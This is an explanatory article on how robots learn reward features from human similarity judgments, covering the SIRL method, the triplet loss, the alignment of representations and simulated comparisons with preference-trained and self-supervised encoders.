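# Learning robot reward features from human similarity judgments

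## Why a robot might learn features before it learns a reward

In robotics and machine learning, reward learning means working out what a person wants a robot to do from the person's demonstrations, corrections, or choices between two behaviours. The robot has to learn which aspects of behaviour matter to the person and how much each one counts. Many systems learn both together in a single neural network. Some researchers argue that the robot should first learn which aspects matter, from questions written for that purpose, and then learn how much weight to give each one.

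Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) motivate Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (*SIRL*) with the example of a home robot carrying a mug of coffee to a table with a laptop on it. If the mug is a favourite, its owner wants it kept low over the table so that it won't break if it slips. If steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's perception, the same owner wants a wide clearance. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, while a single espresso can go right beside it to leave the rest of the table free. The robot may be unable to sense these differences, since its state need not include, for example, whose favourite the mug is. What people want therefore varies from person to person and from day to day, but it still depends on the same quantities, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

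A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through in one execution of a behaviour, here one trip with the mug. A feature is one measurable aspect of behaviour that a person may care about, such as distance from the laptop. A reward function gives each trajectory a number, higher when the person likes it more, and in the simplest case it is a weighted sum of features. Suppose trajectories A and B both pass 30 cm from the laptop, but A passes 10 cm above the table and B passes 20 cm above it. The owner of the favourite mug puts a weight of −1 on distance from the table and +1 on distance from the laptop. With distances in units of 10 cm, A's reward is −1 + 3 = 2 and B's is −2 + 3 = 1. On the steamy day, the weight on table distance becomes +1, so A's reward is 4 and B's is 5, and the ranking reverses even though the trajectories and features haven't changed.

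A robot starts with joint positions or camera pixels rather than features such as distance from the table. For one simulated arm that Bobu and colleagues used for SIRL, a trajectory consists of 21 states of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 numbers in all, but the simulated person's reward depends on only four features. An encoder is a neural network that turns such an input into a short list of numbers, called the input's embedding. The representation is the set of distinctions that the encoder keeps. If two trajectories have the same embedding, any reward computed from it will be the same for both. Anything the encoder keeps can influence the reward, whether or not the person cares about it.

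### Learning a reward from choices

People find it hard to give a trajectory a numerical score, and they may be unable to demonstrate a good one on an arm with many joints, but they can often say which of two trajectories they prefer. In a preference query, a person sees two trajectories and picks one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of feedback to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds on average to answer.

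To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It treats the reward as a hidden score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two trajectories, and the left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers A. With the rewards of 2 and 1 from the favourite-mug morning, the model gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. With the rewards of 4 and 5 from the steamy day, it gives about 0.27. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to give the odds of a win.

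Learning uses the formula to infer rewards from people's answers. A training program adjusts the reward model to make those answers as probable as it can. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice. If the model gives A a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 when the person chooses A and 1.31 when the person chooses B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. That assumption lowers 0.73 to about 0.71 and keeps any prediction from rising above 0.95.

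Earlier researchers had mostly applied such models to hand-coded features, so the answers only had to determine the weights. Christiano and colleagues instead had a deep network compute the reward directly from observations and actions. This let them train simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom using 700 answers from a human rater, but the network had to learn the features from those answers too.

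### How a reward comes to depend on the wrong thing

One choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand choices carry at most 125 bytes. That is very little for working out both what a person cares about and how much. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives a simple example. A person wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. Every query happens to show a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward model that uses only colour fits these answers perfectly, but it may later give a higher reward to a small red box than to a large blue one. Colour here is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the training answers but is not what the person cares about.

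Hwang and colleagues built this situation in simulation, with cubes and computer-generated answers. A reward model trained only on comparisons ranked 98% of held-out pairs correctly in a picking task. When the experimenters swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance. With camera images as input, it fell from 83% to 17%, so the model preferred the wrong cube most of the time. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task brought only marginal gains for models trained on comparisons alone. Adding the reason for each preference, that the cube is larger, helped more. In models trained on two tasks together, it raised accuracy on the swapped colours from 60% to 82%.

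So the problem is partly that there are too few answers and partly that they all come from the same narrow range of situations. An earlier experiment shows the effect of the narrow range. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward for a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon, using 52,326 computer-generated comparisons. The learned reward predicted 97.6% of unseen comparisons correctly, but a robot trained to maximise it succeeded in only 60.3% of attempts, compared with 99.0% for a robot trained on the true reward. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth shrinks along with the distance between them. The network had learned to reward a lower signed difference, which keeps falling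 after the spoon passes the mouth, so moving the spoon behind the patient's head scores higher than feeding the patient.

High accuracy on test questions did not reveal the problem, because the test trajectories resembled the training ones. A robot that optimises a reward seeks the states where the reward is highest, including states that no query showed.

Another result from the same study bears more directly on learning features first. In a task where the robot scratches an itch on a person's arm, the robot succeeded in 1.3% of attempts with the learned reward, against 97.0% with the true reward. Adding data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs did not solve the problem. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether a proper scratch had taken place. The original inputs already contained the low-level information, but the network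 had not learned to combine it into this feature. Because the feature came from an experimenter who already knew what mattered, the result supports the value of having the right feature but leaves open how to get it from ordinary people.

Learning features before the reward leaves far fewer spurious correlations for the robot to pick up, but it does not eliminate them. If an encoder keeps only table distance and laptop distance, the learned reward can't depend on the pose of the robot's elbow. But if every trajectory in the preference queries that stays low over the table also stays clear of the laptop, the robot can't tell from the answers which of the two the person cared about. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022), which argues for the two-step approach, acknowledges that a representation that serves many tasks will contain features irrelevant to any given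 task, and that related features can still lead the robot to learn the wrong reward. The preference queries therefore still need variety.

### Where a representation can come from

The oldest way to get features is for a designer to write them down. A list such as "distance from table, distance from laptop, angle of the mug" is easy to read, and the robot then needs preference answers only to set a few weights. But the designer may miss a feature that matters. If a person steers the robot around a sleeping cat and the list has no feature for cats, the robot can only attribute the detour to the table and laptop, and it learns something false about both. A list that is too long brings back the spurious correlations. People can also add features themselves, one at a time, though this takes some effort.

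Self-supervised learning trains the encoder without human labels, on a task built from the data alone, such as reconstructing the input from the embedding, predicting the next state, or recovering the action that led from one state to another. There is no particular reason why an encoder good at such a task should keep what people care about, though the designer hopes it will. An encoder that must reconstruct the whole arm has to store the elbow's position, which hardly matters to people when the task is moving a mug of coffee, and it may use little of its capacity to represent a few centimetres of clearance from a laptop. Bobu and Peng write that designers then have to specify objectives that will extract the features, instead of specifying the features themselves.

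A third possibility is to take the encoder from a network trained on answers about rewards. If those answers reflect one person's preferences in one context, training only encourages the encoder to keep the information that reward uses. For example, answers from a morning when the laptop did not matter contain no information about the laptop. Training on many rewards at once, with a shared encoder and a separate reward head (the small model that maps an embedding to a reward) for each, captures more of the relevant information. But someone must then choose people and tasks that resemble those the robot will meet later, and divide a fixed number of answers among them.

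The remaining source is answers that people give to teach the representation itself. Bobu and Peng argue that demonstrations show a robot how to do a task, and only indirectly what matters in doing it, so it is better to ask about what matters. SIRL does this with similarity queries. A person sees three trajectories and picks the two most alike, and a training penalty called the triplet loss pulls those two together in the embedding and pushes the third away. Two trips that both keep the mug low and far from the laptop are alike whether or not the person wants such trips today, so in principle the answers should remain useful for more than one reward. The drawback is that people must answer a batch of questions before the robot has learned anything about what they prefer.

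### What would make a representation good

To compare these sources one needs a standard. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, proposed one in a survey of more than 100 papers, which appeared in its conference version in March 2024. They assume that a person judges behaviour through a representation of their own, written φ_H, and that the robot has another, φ_R. The robot's representation is well aligned if it scores high on this measure:

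$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \left\| F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \right\|_2^2 \; - \; \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The sum runs over sequences of states s, which the robot perceives as o_R and the person as o_H. The matrix F translates the robot's embedding into the person's features, and the formula uses the best such matrix. The last term subtracts a penalty for each dimension of the embedding, and λ sets the size of that penalty. The formula is based on four criteria.

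A representation is complete if it captures everything relevant to the task, so that the person's true reward can be expressed in terms of it. The squared error measures this, because no F can recover laptop distance if it is missing from the embedding.

Minimality means leaving out irrelevant information. The penalty on dimensions is only a rough proxy for this, because a single number is enough to store an irrelevant detail such as the colour of a box.

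Simplicity means that the person's features can be recovered from the embedding with little human time and effort. F is therefore a linear map rather than another deep network, which might need many labels to fit. The feeding robot's input did not meet this requirement, even though it contained enough information to calculate the distance between spoon and mouth. It gave the signed difference between them, and no linear map can turn a signed number into its absolute value, which was the step the network got wrong.

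Explainability, meaning that people can inspect what the robot has learned, has no term of its own in the formula. Bobu and colleagues argue that it requires almost nothing extra once the features are easy to recover, because the robot can show a person examples labelled with its current estimates of those features, provided the person can understand the translation.

Their survey rates the main kinds of representation roughly as follows. It puts embeddings trained on answers about rewards in the same row as those trained on answers about the representation.

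| Representation | Completeness | Minimality | Simplicity | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | Complete | Very large | Hard | Black box |
| Designer's feature list | May lack features | Grows with the list | Easy if complete and short | High |
| Self-supervised embedding | May keep the wrong information | Small by design | Easy only if it kept the right information | Perhaps, to the designer |
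| Embedding trained with human supervision | More likely to keep what is relevant | Small by design | Easy only if it kept the right information | Perhaps, to the designer |

These ratings rest on few measurements. Bobu and colleagues found three studies that had measured alignment in a comparable way, and Bobu was the lead author of two. They also acknowledge that they offer no practical method for maximising the formula. The obstacle is that nobody can write down φ_H. A robot could ask people to label trajectories with feature values, but people are notoriously imprecise with such numbers. Judgements that two trajectories are alike also depend on φ_H, and they don't require anyone to give a number.

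## How judgments about three trajectories train an encoder

A person can answer a similarity query about three trajectories by picking either the two most alike or the odd one out, since each choice implies the other. For SIRL, Bobu and colleagues record each answer as (P1, P2, N), where P1 and P2 are the two similar trajectories, in either order, and N is the dissimilar one.

Suppose a robot carries a coffee mug on three trips. On the first two, the mug passes 10 cm above the table and 30 cm from the laptop, but the robot tucks its elbow in on the first and sticks it out on the second. On the third, the elbow is tucked in again, and the mug passes 20 cm above the table and 20 cm from the laptop. Someone thinking about the mug will pair the first two trips, but a program that compares joint positions might well pair the first and third. From the person's answer, the robot can learn that a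 large difference at the elbow matters less than a small one in clearance, which it can't learn from its own sensors.

A similarity query has three possible answers, so each answer carries at most 1.58 bits, compared with one bit for a preference query. SIRL's gain doesn't come from this difference, so the case for it rests on the kind of information in the answers.

### Why people compare instead of rating

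A simpler question would be whether two trajectories are similar, or how similar they are on a scale of one to ten. People would then need a threshold or scale of their own, which Bobu and colleagues avoid because people judge better by comparison. They cite *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005), which reviews evidence that people can tell two neighbouring stimuli apart perfectly when they compare them, yet do badly when they label each one by its place in the set. In the experiments on line length, the labels carried between 2.4 and 3 bits, enough to identify only five to eight lengths without error. People's labels also drift towards the stimulus they saw just before, so a clearance that follows a very wide one tends to seem wider than it is. These experiments used tones, lines and other stimuli that vary in one respect, so they are only indirect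 evidence about robot trajectories.

Comparisons also make it easier to combine answers from several people, as SIRL does. Two people may use a rating scale differently, with one giving a seven out of ten where the other gives a five. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), a study of image networks, notes that triplets don't require people to interpret a scale in the same way. Ratings, however, can express finer differences than choices. *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments* compared the two methods on answers from online workers and found triplets significantly better for extracting what was particular to each subject.

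The drawback is that an answer depends on the third item. *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia*, a study of word meaning, gives the example of "cow" and "dolphin", which may be the closest pair when the third word is "music" but not when it is "calf". The study included almost every pair of words in more than one question to even out this effect. SIRL's simulated queries are drawn at random from a large set of trajectories, so the same pair will rarely come up twice, and the encoder has to even out the effect across pairs that resemble each other.

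### The triplet loss

To learn from an answer, the program needs a measure of how far apart two trajectories are. SIRL uses the squared distance between their embeddings:

$$d(\xi_1, \xi_2) = \left\| \phi(\xi_1) - \phi(\xi_2) \right\|_2^2$$

Here ξ stands for a trajectory and φ for the encoder. In two dimensions this is Pythagoras without the square root. The triplet loss then compares two of these distances:

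$$\mathcal{L}_{trip}(A, P, N) = \max\big(d(A, P) - d(A, N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

A is the anchor, from which the program measures both distances. P is the positive, which should be close to the anchor, and N is the negative, which should be far from it. The loss is zero when N is farther from A than P is, by at least the margin α.

SIRL takes this loss from Balntas, Riba and colleagues (2016), in *Learning local feature descriptors with triplets and shallow convolutional neural networks*, who used it to match small patches of photographs. Their anchor and positive were two views of the same physical point, and the negative showed a different point. The loss ignores the distance between the positive and the negative. In a similarity query that distance matters, because none of the three trajectories is the anchor. The person has said that P1 and P2 are the closest of all three pairs, and as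 *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* explains, such an answer amounts to two inequalities: P1 is closer to P2 than to N, and P2 is closer to P1 than to N. Bobu and colleagues therefore add up two triplet losses, with P1 as the anchor in one and P2 in the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sim}(\phi) = \sum_{i} \Big[ \mathcal{L}_{trip}(P_1^i, P_2^i, N^i) + \mathcal{L}_{trip}(P_2^i, P_1^i, N^i) \Big]$$

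The sum runs over all the answers. Swapping P1 and P2 leaves it unchanged, as it should, since the person didn't put them in any order.

Suppose the margin is 1 and the encoder places a query's trajectories at P1 = (0, 0), P2 = (1, 0) and N = (1, 1). The squared distance is 1 from P1 to P2, 2 from P1 to N, and 1 from P2 to N. The loss is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 with P1 as the anchor and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 with P2 as the anchor. If only P1 were used as the anchor, there would be no loss to reduce, even though P2 is as close to N as it is to P1.

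Gradient descent moves each point a short way in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The first term is exactly at its threshold, where its gradient is usually taken to be zero, so only the second term affects the step. The second term's gradient is 2(P1 − P2) = (−2, 0) for P1, 2(N − P1) = (2, 2) for P2, and 2(P2 − N) = (0, −2) for N. With a step size of 0.1, the program subtracts a tenth of each gradient from the corresponding point, which moves P1 to (0.2, 0), P2 to (0.8, −0.2) and N to (1, 1.2).

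| Pair | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| P1 and N | 2 | 2.08 |
| P2 and N | 1 | 2.00 |

The two terms are now 0.40 − 2.08 + 1 and 0.40 − 2.00 + 1. Both are negative, so the loss is 0, and this query has no further effect unless later steps move the points back.

Real training changes the encoder's parameters instead of moving the points directly. Every trajectory goes through the same encoder, so a change that fixes one query also moves the embeddings in all the others, unlike in the example. Sharing the parameters also lets the encoder place trajectories that no query has shown, such as a new trip with the mug, which would be impossible if training only moved individual points. Bobu and colleagues made 3,000 passes through the answers in batches of 64.

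Results from Balntas and colleagues suggest how much the third distance helps. They measured the negative's distance from both the anchor and the positive, and used whichever was shorter. For any one query, the resulting loss is the larger of SIRL's two terms instead of their sum, so it reaches zero in exactly the same cases. When they set their system to recognise 95% of true matches, the change cut the average rate of false matches from 6.79% to 6.47%. This gain is small, and it was measured on photographs where the anchor and positive were interchangeable.

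### What the margin does

A positive margin α prevents a useless encoder that gives every trajectory the same embedding from achieving zero loss. Every distance would be zero, so each of the two terms would equal α and the loss on every query would be 2α, which is zero only if α is zero.

But a positive margin can't fix an encoder that has already collapsed. The gradient of a squared distance is proportional to the gap between the two points, so when all the points coincide, the loss is 2α but its gradient is zero. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) describes two image-recognition projects that trained on the hardest triplets they could find. The one that used batches of thousands of images ended up with collapsed embeddings, while the one that used batches of 72 did not. Both had labels of who was in each picture, so a program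 could assemble as many triplets as it needed. SIRL has only the triplets that people have answered, which gives it less opportunity to cause this kind of collapse, but it also can't easily replace queries that no longer improve the encoder.

If an encoder can scale its embeddings freely, a margin of 4 can be met by the same arrangement as a margin of 1, at twice the size. For example, embeddings at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1.1) already put P1 and P2 closest together, but with a margin of 1 their loss is 0.79. Multiplying every coordinate by three brings the loss to zero without changing the shape of the triangle. *FaceNet* (2015), a face-recognition system, prevents this by fixing every embedding's length at 1, so that no squared distance can exceed 4. A margin above 4 cannot be satisfied, and *A Fair Classifier Embracing Triplet Collapse* (2023) calls it an "outrageous margin" because training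 then never stops moving the points. Bobu and colleagues mention no such limit on SIRL's embeddings, and although they list their learning rates and batch sizes, they give no value for the margin, α.

### What the answers determine

The three trips with the mug show how a person's answer can weaken a feature that doesn't matter. Suppose the encoder stores table distance, laptop distance and elbow position as three numbers. The first trip is at (1, 3, 0), the second at (1, 3, 2) and the third at (2, 2, 0). The person judges the first two most similar, but the squared distance between them is 4, while the squared distance between the first and third is 2. With a margin of 1, the loss is 3, all from the term that uses the first trip as its anchor. If the encoder halves the elbow coordinate, the second trip moves to (1, 3, 1), its squared distance from the first falls to 1, and the loss drops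 to zero.

At that point half the elbow signal remains, and further training on this query won't remove it. Another query with a bigger difference at the elbow might shrink it further. Similarity answers therefore reduce irrelevant information only to the extent that it conflicts with them. SIRL's encoders also have room to keep some irrelevant information, since they output six numbers while the simulated person cares about four features.

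The answers constrain individual coordinates even less. Rotating, reflecting or shifting all the embeddings together changes no distance, so the loss stays the same. For example, suppose trip A has table distance 1 and laptop distance 3, and trip B has 2 and 3. If the encoder stores exactly those numbers, the squared distance between the two embeddings is 1. Rotating the embeddings by 45 degrees and flipping the sign of the first coordinate moves A to about (1.41, 2.83) and B to about (0.71, 3.54), but their squared distance is still 1. The first coordinate is now laptop distance minus table distance, divided by √2, and the second is their sum divided by √2. The owner would name neither as a feature, so a person inspecting the embedding one number at a time could easily conclude that the robot had learned nothing sensible.

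This does not harm the reward, because any linear reward on the original features has an equivalent on the new coordinates. The owner of the favourite mug, who wants it low and far from the laptop, has a reward of laptop distance minus table distance, which is √2 times the first coordinate. On the steamy day, the reward is the sum of the two distances, which is √2 times the second coordinate. For the same reason, the alignment formula of Bobu, Peng and colleagues allows a linear map between the robot's embedding and the person's features before it measures error.

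*Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) proves that if points densely fill a connected region, the answers to all triple comparisons determine their arrangement except for its position, rotation, reflection and scale. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) studies how fully comparisons determine the arrangement of points on a sphere, where FaceNet places its embeddings.

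SIRL is far from that ideal. For the simulated arm, Bobu and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs of start and goal positions. Even one trajectory per pair would give about 167 billion possible triplets, and their largest simulated training set had 1,000. *A View From Somewhere* (2023) gathered many more judgments, 638,180 odd-one-out choices on 4,921 faces, but these still covered only 0.003% of the possible triplets. Most of the arrangement therefore comes from how the network generalises, which the theorem does not guarantee. The theorem also assumes consistent answers based on a single measure of distance. Real answers depend on how heavily a person weighs one feature against another, which some participants in SIRL's user study found hard to decide.

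### When a designer decides what is similar

Many vision researchers train encoders on similar and dissimilar examples without asking people to judge similarity. A program crops an image or changes its colours, then treats the original and the altered version as a similar pair. Another image serves as the dissimilar example. This is contrastive learning by data augmentation, a form of self-supervised learning. Its great advantage is that a program can produce millions of examples at no labelling cost.

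But the designer who chooses the alterations also chooses what the encoder learns to ignore. Random changes of colour teach it to ignore colour. That would have helped the robot that confused large boxes with red ones, but it would hurt a robot whose owner wants the red mug handled with special care. Features that the alterations never change can also cause problems. If two images show an arm with the same clearance but different elbow positions, training treats them as different and pushes them apart. Bobu and colleagues expect such an encoder to keep distractor features that are not part of the person's own representation. The encoder also needs to learn that two different safe trips past a laptop are alike, but cropping images of one trip cannot produce the other.

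Similarity queries let the person make that decision, but they provide much less data. Bobu and colleagues think the designers' rules in self-supervised learning could still remove many of the spurious features with little effort, while human answers correct what remains. They leave open how best to combine the two.

### Pre-training with a variational autoencoder

They did try one combination, in which they pre-trained SIRL's encoder as a variational autoencoder (VAE) before collecting any answers. The method comes from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An ordinary autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses the input into an embedding, and the decoder reconstructs the input from that embedding. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error.

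A VAE adds noise between the encoder and the decoder. For each number in the embedding, the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ, and the program draws a random value from the bell curve they describe and gives it to the decoder. The program computes this value as μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard bell curve, so that the error can be passed back through the random draw. A small change in μ or σ then changes the value predictably, which allows ordinary gradient descent to work.

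The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{VAE} = \text{reconstruction error} + \lambda \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's bell curves are from the standard one with mean 0 and spread 1. For a single number, it is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 2 when μ = 2 and σ = 1. Including this term in the loss makes nearby embeddings more likely to decode to similar trajectories. Without it, training could make the noise negligible by shrinking every σ and scattering the means far apart, and the points in between might decode to nonsense. Bobu and colleagues gave the term a weight λ of 0.01, so a mean of 2 adds only 0.02 to the loss.

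*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes generating data as a kind of auxiliary task that may lead to abstractions useful for later predictions. SIRL pre-trains its encoder as part of a VAE, then continues training it with the triplet loss, so people's answers to the queries only have to reshape an existing embedding. Whether that saves them work depends on what information the VAE has kept, since its loss gives no special importance to distance from the laptop. In simulated tests, pre-training helped SIRL in a small grid world but made it worse on the robot arm.

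### Learning a reward on the frozen encoder

The second stage starts once the encoder is ready. Bobu and colleagues freeze its parameters and add a reward head. A person answers preference queries, the encoder turns both trajectories into embeddings, the head gives each embedding a reward, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the two rewards into a probability. Training adjusts the head to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

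$$\mathcal{L}_{pref}(\theta) = -\sum_i \Big[ \ell_i \log P_\theta(A_i \succ B_i) + (1 - \ell_i) \log P_\theta(B_i \succ A_i) \Big]$$

Here θ is the head's parameters, and ℓ is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. One of the two terms is therefore zero for each query, which leaves the usual penalty, the negative log of the predicted probability of the person's choice.

If rewards of 2 and 1 rank a pair correctly, this loss is 0.31, and doubling them to 4 and 2 reduces it to 0.13 without changing the ranking. When a person's answers are consistent, the rewards can therefore keep growing as long as training continues, so Bobu and colleagues add a penalty on large rewards.

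For the arm, the head has two hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about a million parameters, but it takes only six numbers per trajectory as input instead of 2,037. This smaller input should reduce the number of preference answers needed. When the owner's wishes change, or someone else takes over the robot, only the preference stage has to be repeated, and the people who state their preferences needn't be the ones who answered the similarity queries.

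Freezing also prevents preference answers from adding a feature that the encoder missed. Suppose the trips in every similarity query differed clearly in their height over the table but hardly at all in their distance from the laptop. An encoder could satisfy all the answers using height alone. If the owner then compares two trips, both 10 cm above the table, with one passing 10 cm from the laptop and the other 30 cm, the two have the same embedding, so every reward head gives them the same reward. The Bradley-Terry probability is exactly 0.5, and the penalty is 0.69 whichever trip the owner prefers. A bigger head or a hundred more preference answers won't change that. Unfreezing the encoder would let the preference answers add laptop distance, but it would also let them add spurious correlations, and in the simulated tests SIRL did better with its encoder frozen. The other remedy is to return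 to the first stage and ask similarity queries in which the distance from the laptop varies.

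## Simulated comparison with self-supervised and preference-trained encoders

Bobu and colleagues built two simulated worlds, with a short program in place of the person, to compare SIRL with encoders trained in other ways. Because they chose the features, they could check whether an encoder had found them, which is hard to do with a real person's features.

### Two worlds and a simulated person

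GridRobot is a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles. The robot carries a cup from one corner to the opposite one in nine states. The input has 19 numbers: the x and y position in each state and the final angle of the cup, which takes one of seven values from −90° to 90°. The simulated person cares about four features, the distances to the three objects and the absolute value of the angle. A linear map can't compute distances or absolute values from these inputs, so the encoder has to learn a nonlinear function even in this small environment.

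The grid is small, though. If each step goes one square up, down or sideways, only 70 nine-state routes connect two opposite corners. With seven angles, that makes 490 trajectories.

JacoRobot is a simulated arm with seven joints on a tabletop, with a laptop and a human figure nearby. Each state gives the positions and orientations of the joints and objects. Many of the 2,037 input numbers depend on each other, since turning the shoulder moves every joint beyond it. The simulated person again cares about four features:

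- the height of the robot's hand above the table
- how upright the hand is
- the horizontal distance from the hand to the laptop, so that passing high above the laptop still counts as close
- the horizontal distance from the hand to the human figure, where a position in front of the figure counts as closer than one at its side

Bobu and colleagues generated trajectories for the arm by computing the shortest path for each of 10,000 pairs of start and goal positions. They then bent each path at up to three random states, spreading each bend smoothly along the path.

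The simulated person answers a similarity query by computing the four features of each trajectory and picking the two that are closest in those features. For a preference query, it computes a weighted sum of each trajectory's features and picks the trajectory with the higher total. The robot receives the raw inputs and the answers, but never the features or the weights.

A simplified grid example, with only laptop distance and cup angle as features, shows what the encoder should learn. One trajectory stays far from the laptop with the cup on its side. The trajectories that SIRL places nearest to it match it on both features but take different routes. Another trajectory passes close to the laptop with the cup tilted. SIRL places it far from trajectories that keep the cup upright and avoid the laptop, even though their routes look similar.

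### The competing encoders

All the encoders output six numbers, and within each world they are the same size. They differ in the data used to train them before the robot learns a new person's reward. In the table, N is the number of answers available for training the encoder.

| Encoder | What trains it | Human answers | During reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | Similarity queries | N | Frozen |
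| SIRL with VAE | Reconstruction, then similarity queries | N | Frozen |
| VAE | Reconstruction | None | Unfrozen |
| MultiPref | Preference queries to 10 or 50 simulated people | N, divided equally | Unfrozen |
| SinglePref | Preference queries to one simulated person | N | Unfrozen |
| Random | Nothing | None | Unfrozen |

The VAE (variational autoencoder) represents self-supervised learning in this comparison. If it did as well as SIRL, there would be little reason to ask people about similarity.

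MultiPref trains one encoder on many people's rewards, in the hope that good features will emerge as a by-product. If the robot had each person's exact reward, a few people would be enough. Suppose the only features are laptop distance and table distance. One person's reward is laptop distance minus table distance, and another's is the sum of the two. If a trajectory has rewards of 2 and 4, its laptop distance must be 3 and its table distance 1. In the same way, four people with sufficiently different weights would determine four features. But a handful of comparisons gives only a rough idea of each person's reward.

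SinglePref learns from a hypothetical ideal user who gives all the features equal weight. Every feature affects this user's answers, but only through the total. A trip with a table distance of 1 and a laptop distance of 3 has the same total as a trip with distances of 3 and 1, so an encoder could give both the same embedding and still predict every answer. The owner of the favourite mug, who wants it low and far from the laptop, would give the first trip a reward of 2 and the second a reward of −2.

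Random is an encoder with its initial random parameters. It has learned nothing from people, so it hasn't picked up spurious correlations from them. It isn't frozen during reward learning, so it learns the features and the reward together from one person's preference answers. For the arm, this means training about 4.2 million parameters, compared with about 1.1 million for SIRL, which trains only the head on top of its frozen encoder.

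### Two ways to score an encoder

The first score, feature prediction error (FPE), measures how well a linear model can recover the true features from the embedding. Bobu and colleagues froze each encoder and labelled a set of trajectories with their normalised true features. They then fitted a linear regression from embeddings to features on 80% of the trajectories. FPE is the mean squared error on the other 20%, so lower is better. They measured it for values of N from 100 to 1,000.

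Suppose the features run from 0 to 1 and a trajectory's true values are 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. If the regression predicts 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0.16. Their mean is 0.045, and nearly all of it comes from the last feature. An embedding that missed every feature by 0.21 would score about the same, so a moderate FPE can mean either that one feature is missing or that all four are captured imprecisely.

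FPE is close to the error term in the alignment formula of Bobu, Peng and colleagues. It measures completeness and simplicity together, but not minimality. An embedding with the four true features and two spurious ones could have an FPE of zero, yet a reward learned from it could still depend on the spurious features.

That is one reason for a second score, test preference accuracy (TPA). Bobu and colleagues drew 20 random test rewards, each a new set of weights on the four features. For each reward, they generated preference queries and set aside 20% for testing. They then put a new reward head on the encoder and trained it on between 10 and 190 of the remaining answers. TPA is the share of test queries in which the learned reward ranked the simulated person's chosen trajectory higher, averaged over the 20 rewards. Guessing gives 0.5. They repeated the test with encoders trained on 100,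 500 and 1,000 answers.

### What happened with 1,000 queries

With 1,000 similarity queries, both versions of SIRL had higher TPA and lower FPE than every other encoder in both worlds, so the encoders that best recovered the features also best predicted new preferences. Bobu and colleagues plot the scores as curves and discuss the order of the methods more than the size of the differences.

In GridRobot, TPA was nearly the same whether the encoder had learned from 100, 500 or 1,000 similarity queries. The paper attributes this to the world being simple enough to learn from a small amount of data. The count of 490 trajectories supports this explanation, since 1,000 queries with three trajectories each would show the average trajectory about six times.

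The preference-trained encoders did not improve steadily with the number of simulated people. In GridRobot, MultiPref with ten people had a lower FPE than SinglePref or MultiPref with 50, and MultiPref with 50 was worse than Random. Bobu and colleagues suggest that SinglePref overfitted to the one preference it was trained on, while dividing the answers among 50 people left too few for each. At 100 queries, the ten people give ten answers each and the 50 people give two. At 1,000 queries, the 50 people still give only 20 each. More people did not reliably improve TPA on the arm either.

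Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) later found a similar pattern in *Context Matters*. They trained the same kind of encoder on a simulated Jaco arm, with 1, 10, 25 or 50 simulated people and three features per world. With 100 queries to divide among the people, the encoders trained on 1 and 10 people were the two best in most cases. With 300 queries, the best were usually those trained on 10 and 25 people, though the single-person encoder remained competitive. They attribute the larger groups' poor results at 100 queries to having so few answers per person. They did not test a similarity-trained encoder, so their results bear only on how to divide preference answers.

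*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives an error bound for reward models that adapt to individual raters. Collecting more answers per rater reduces the part of the error that comes from variation within each rater's answers, but only adding raters can reduce the part that comes from differences between them. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest with one answer from each of as many raters as possible.

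This doesn't necessarily contradict the simulations, because a bound limits how large the error can be but doesn't predict which of two networks will do better after 100 answers. The simulated people also differ in only four weights, so ten of them cover the possibilities fairly well. Forty more add little variety, and each requires fitting another reward head. The extra people could help more in a real population, where they may care about something the first ten ignore.

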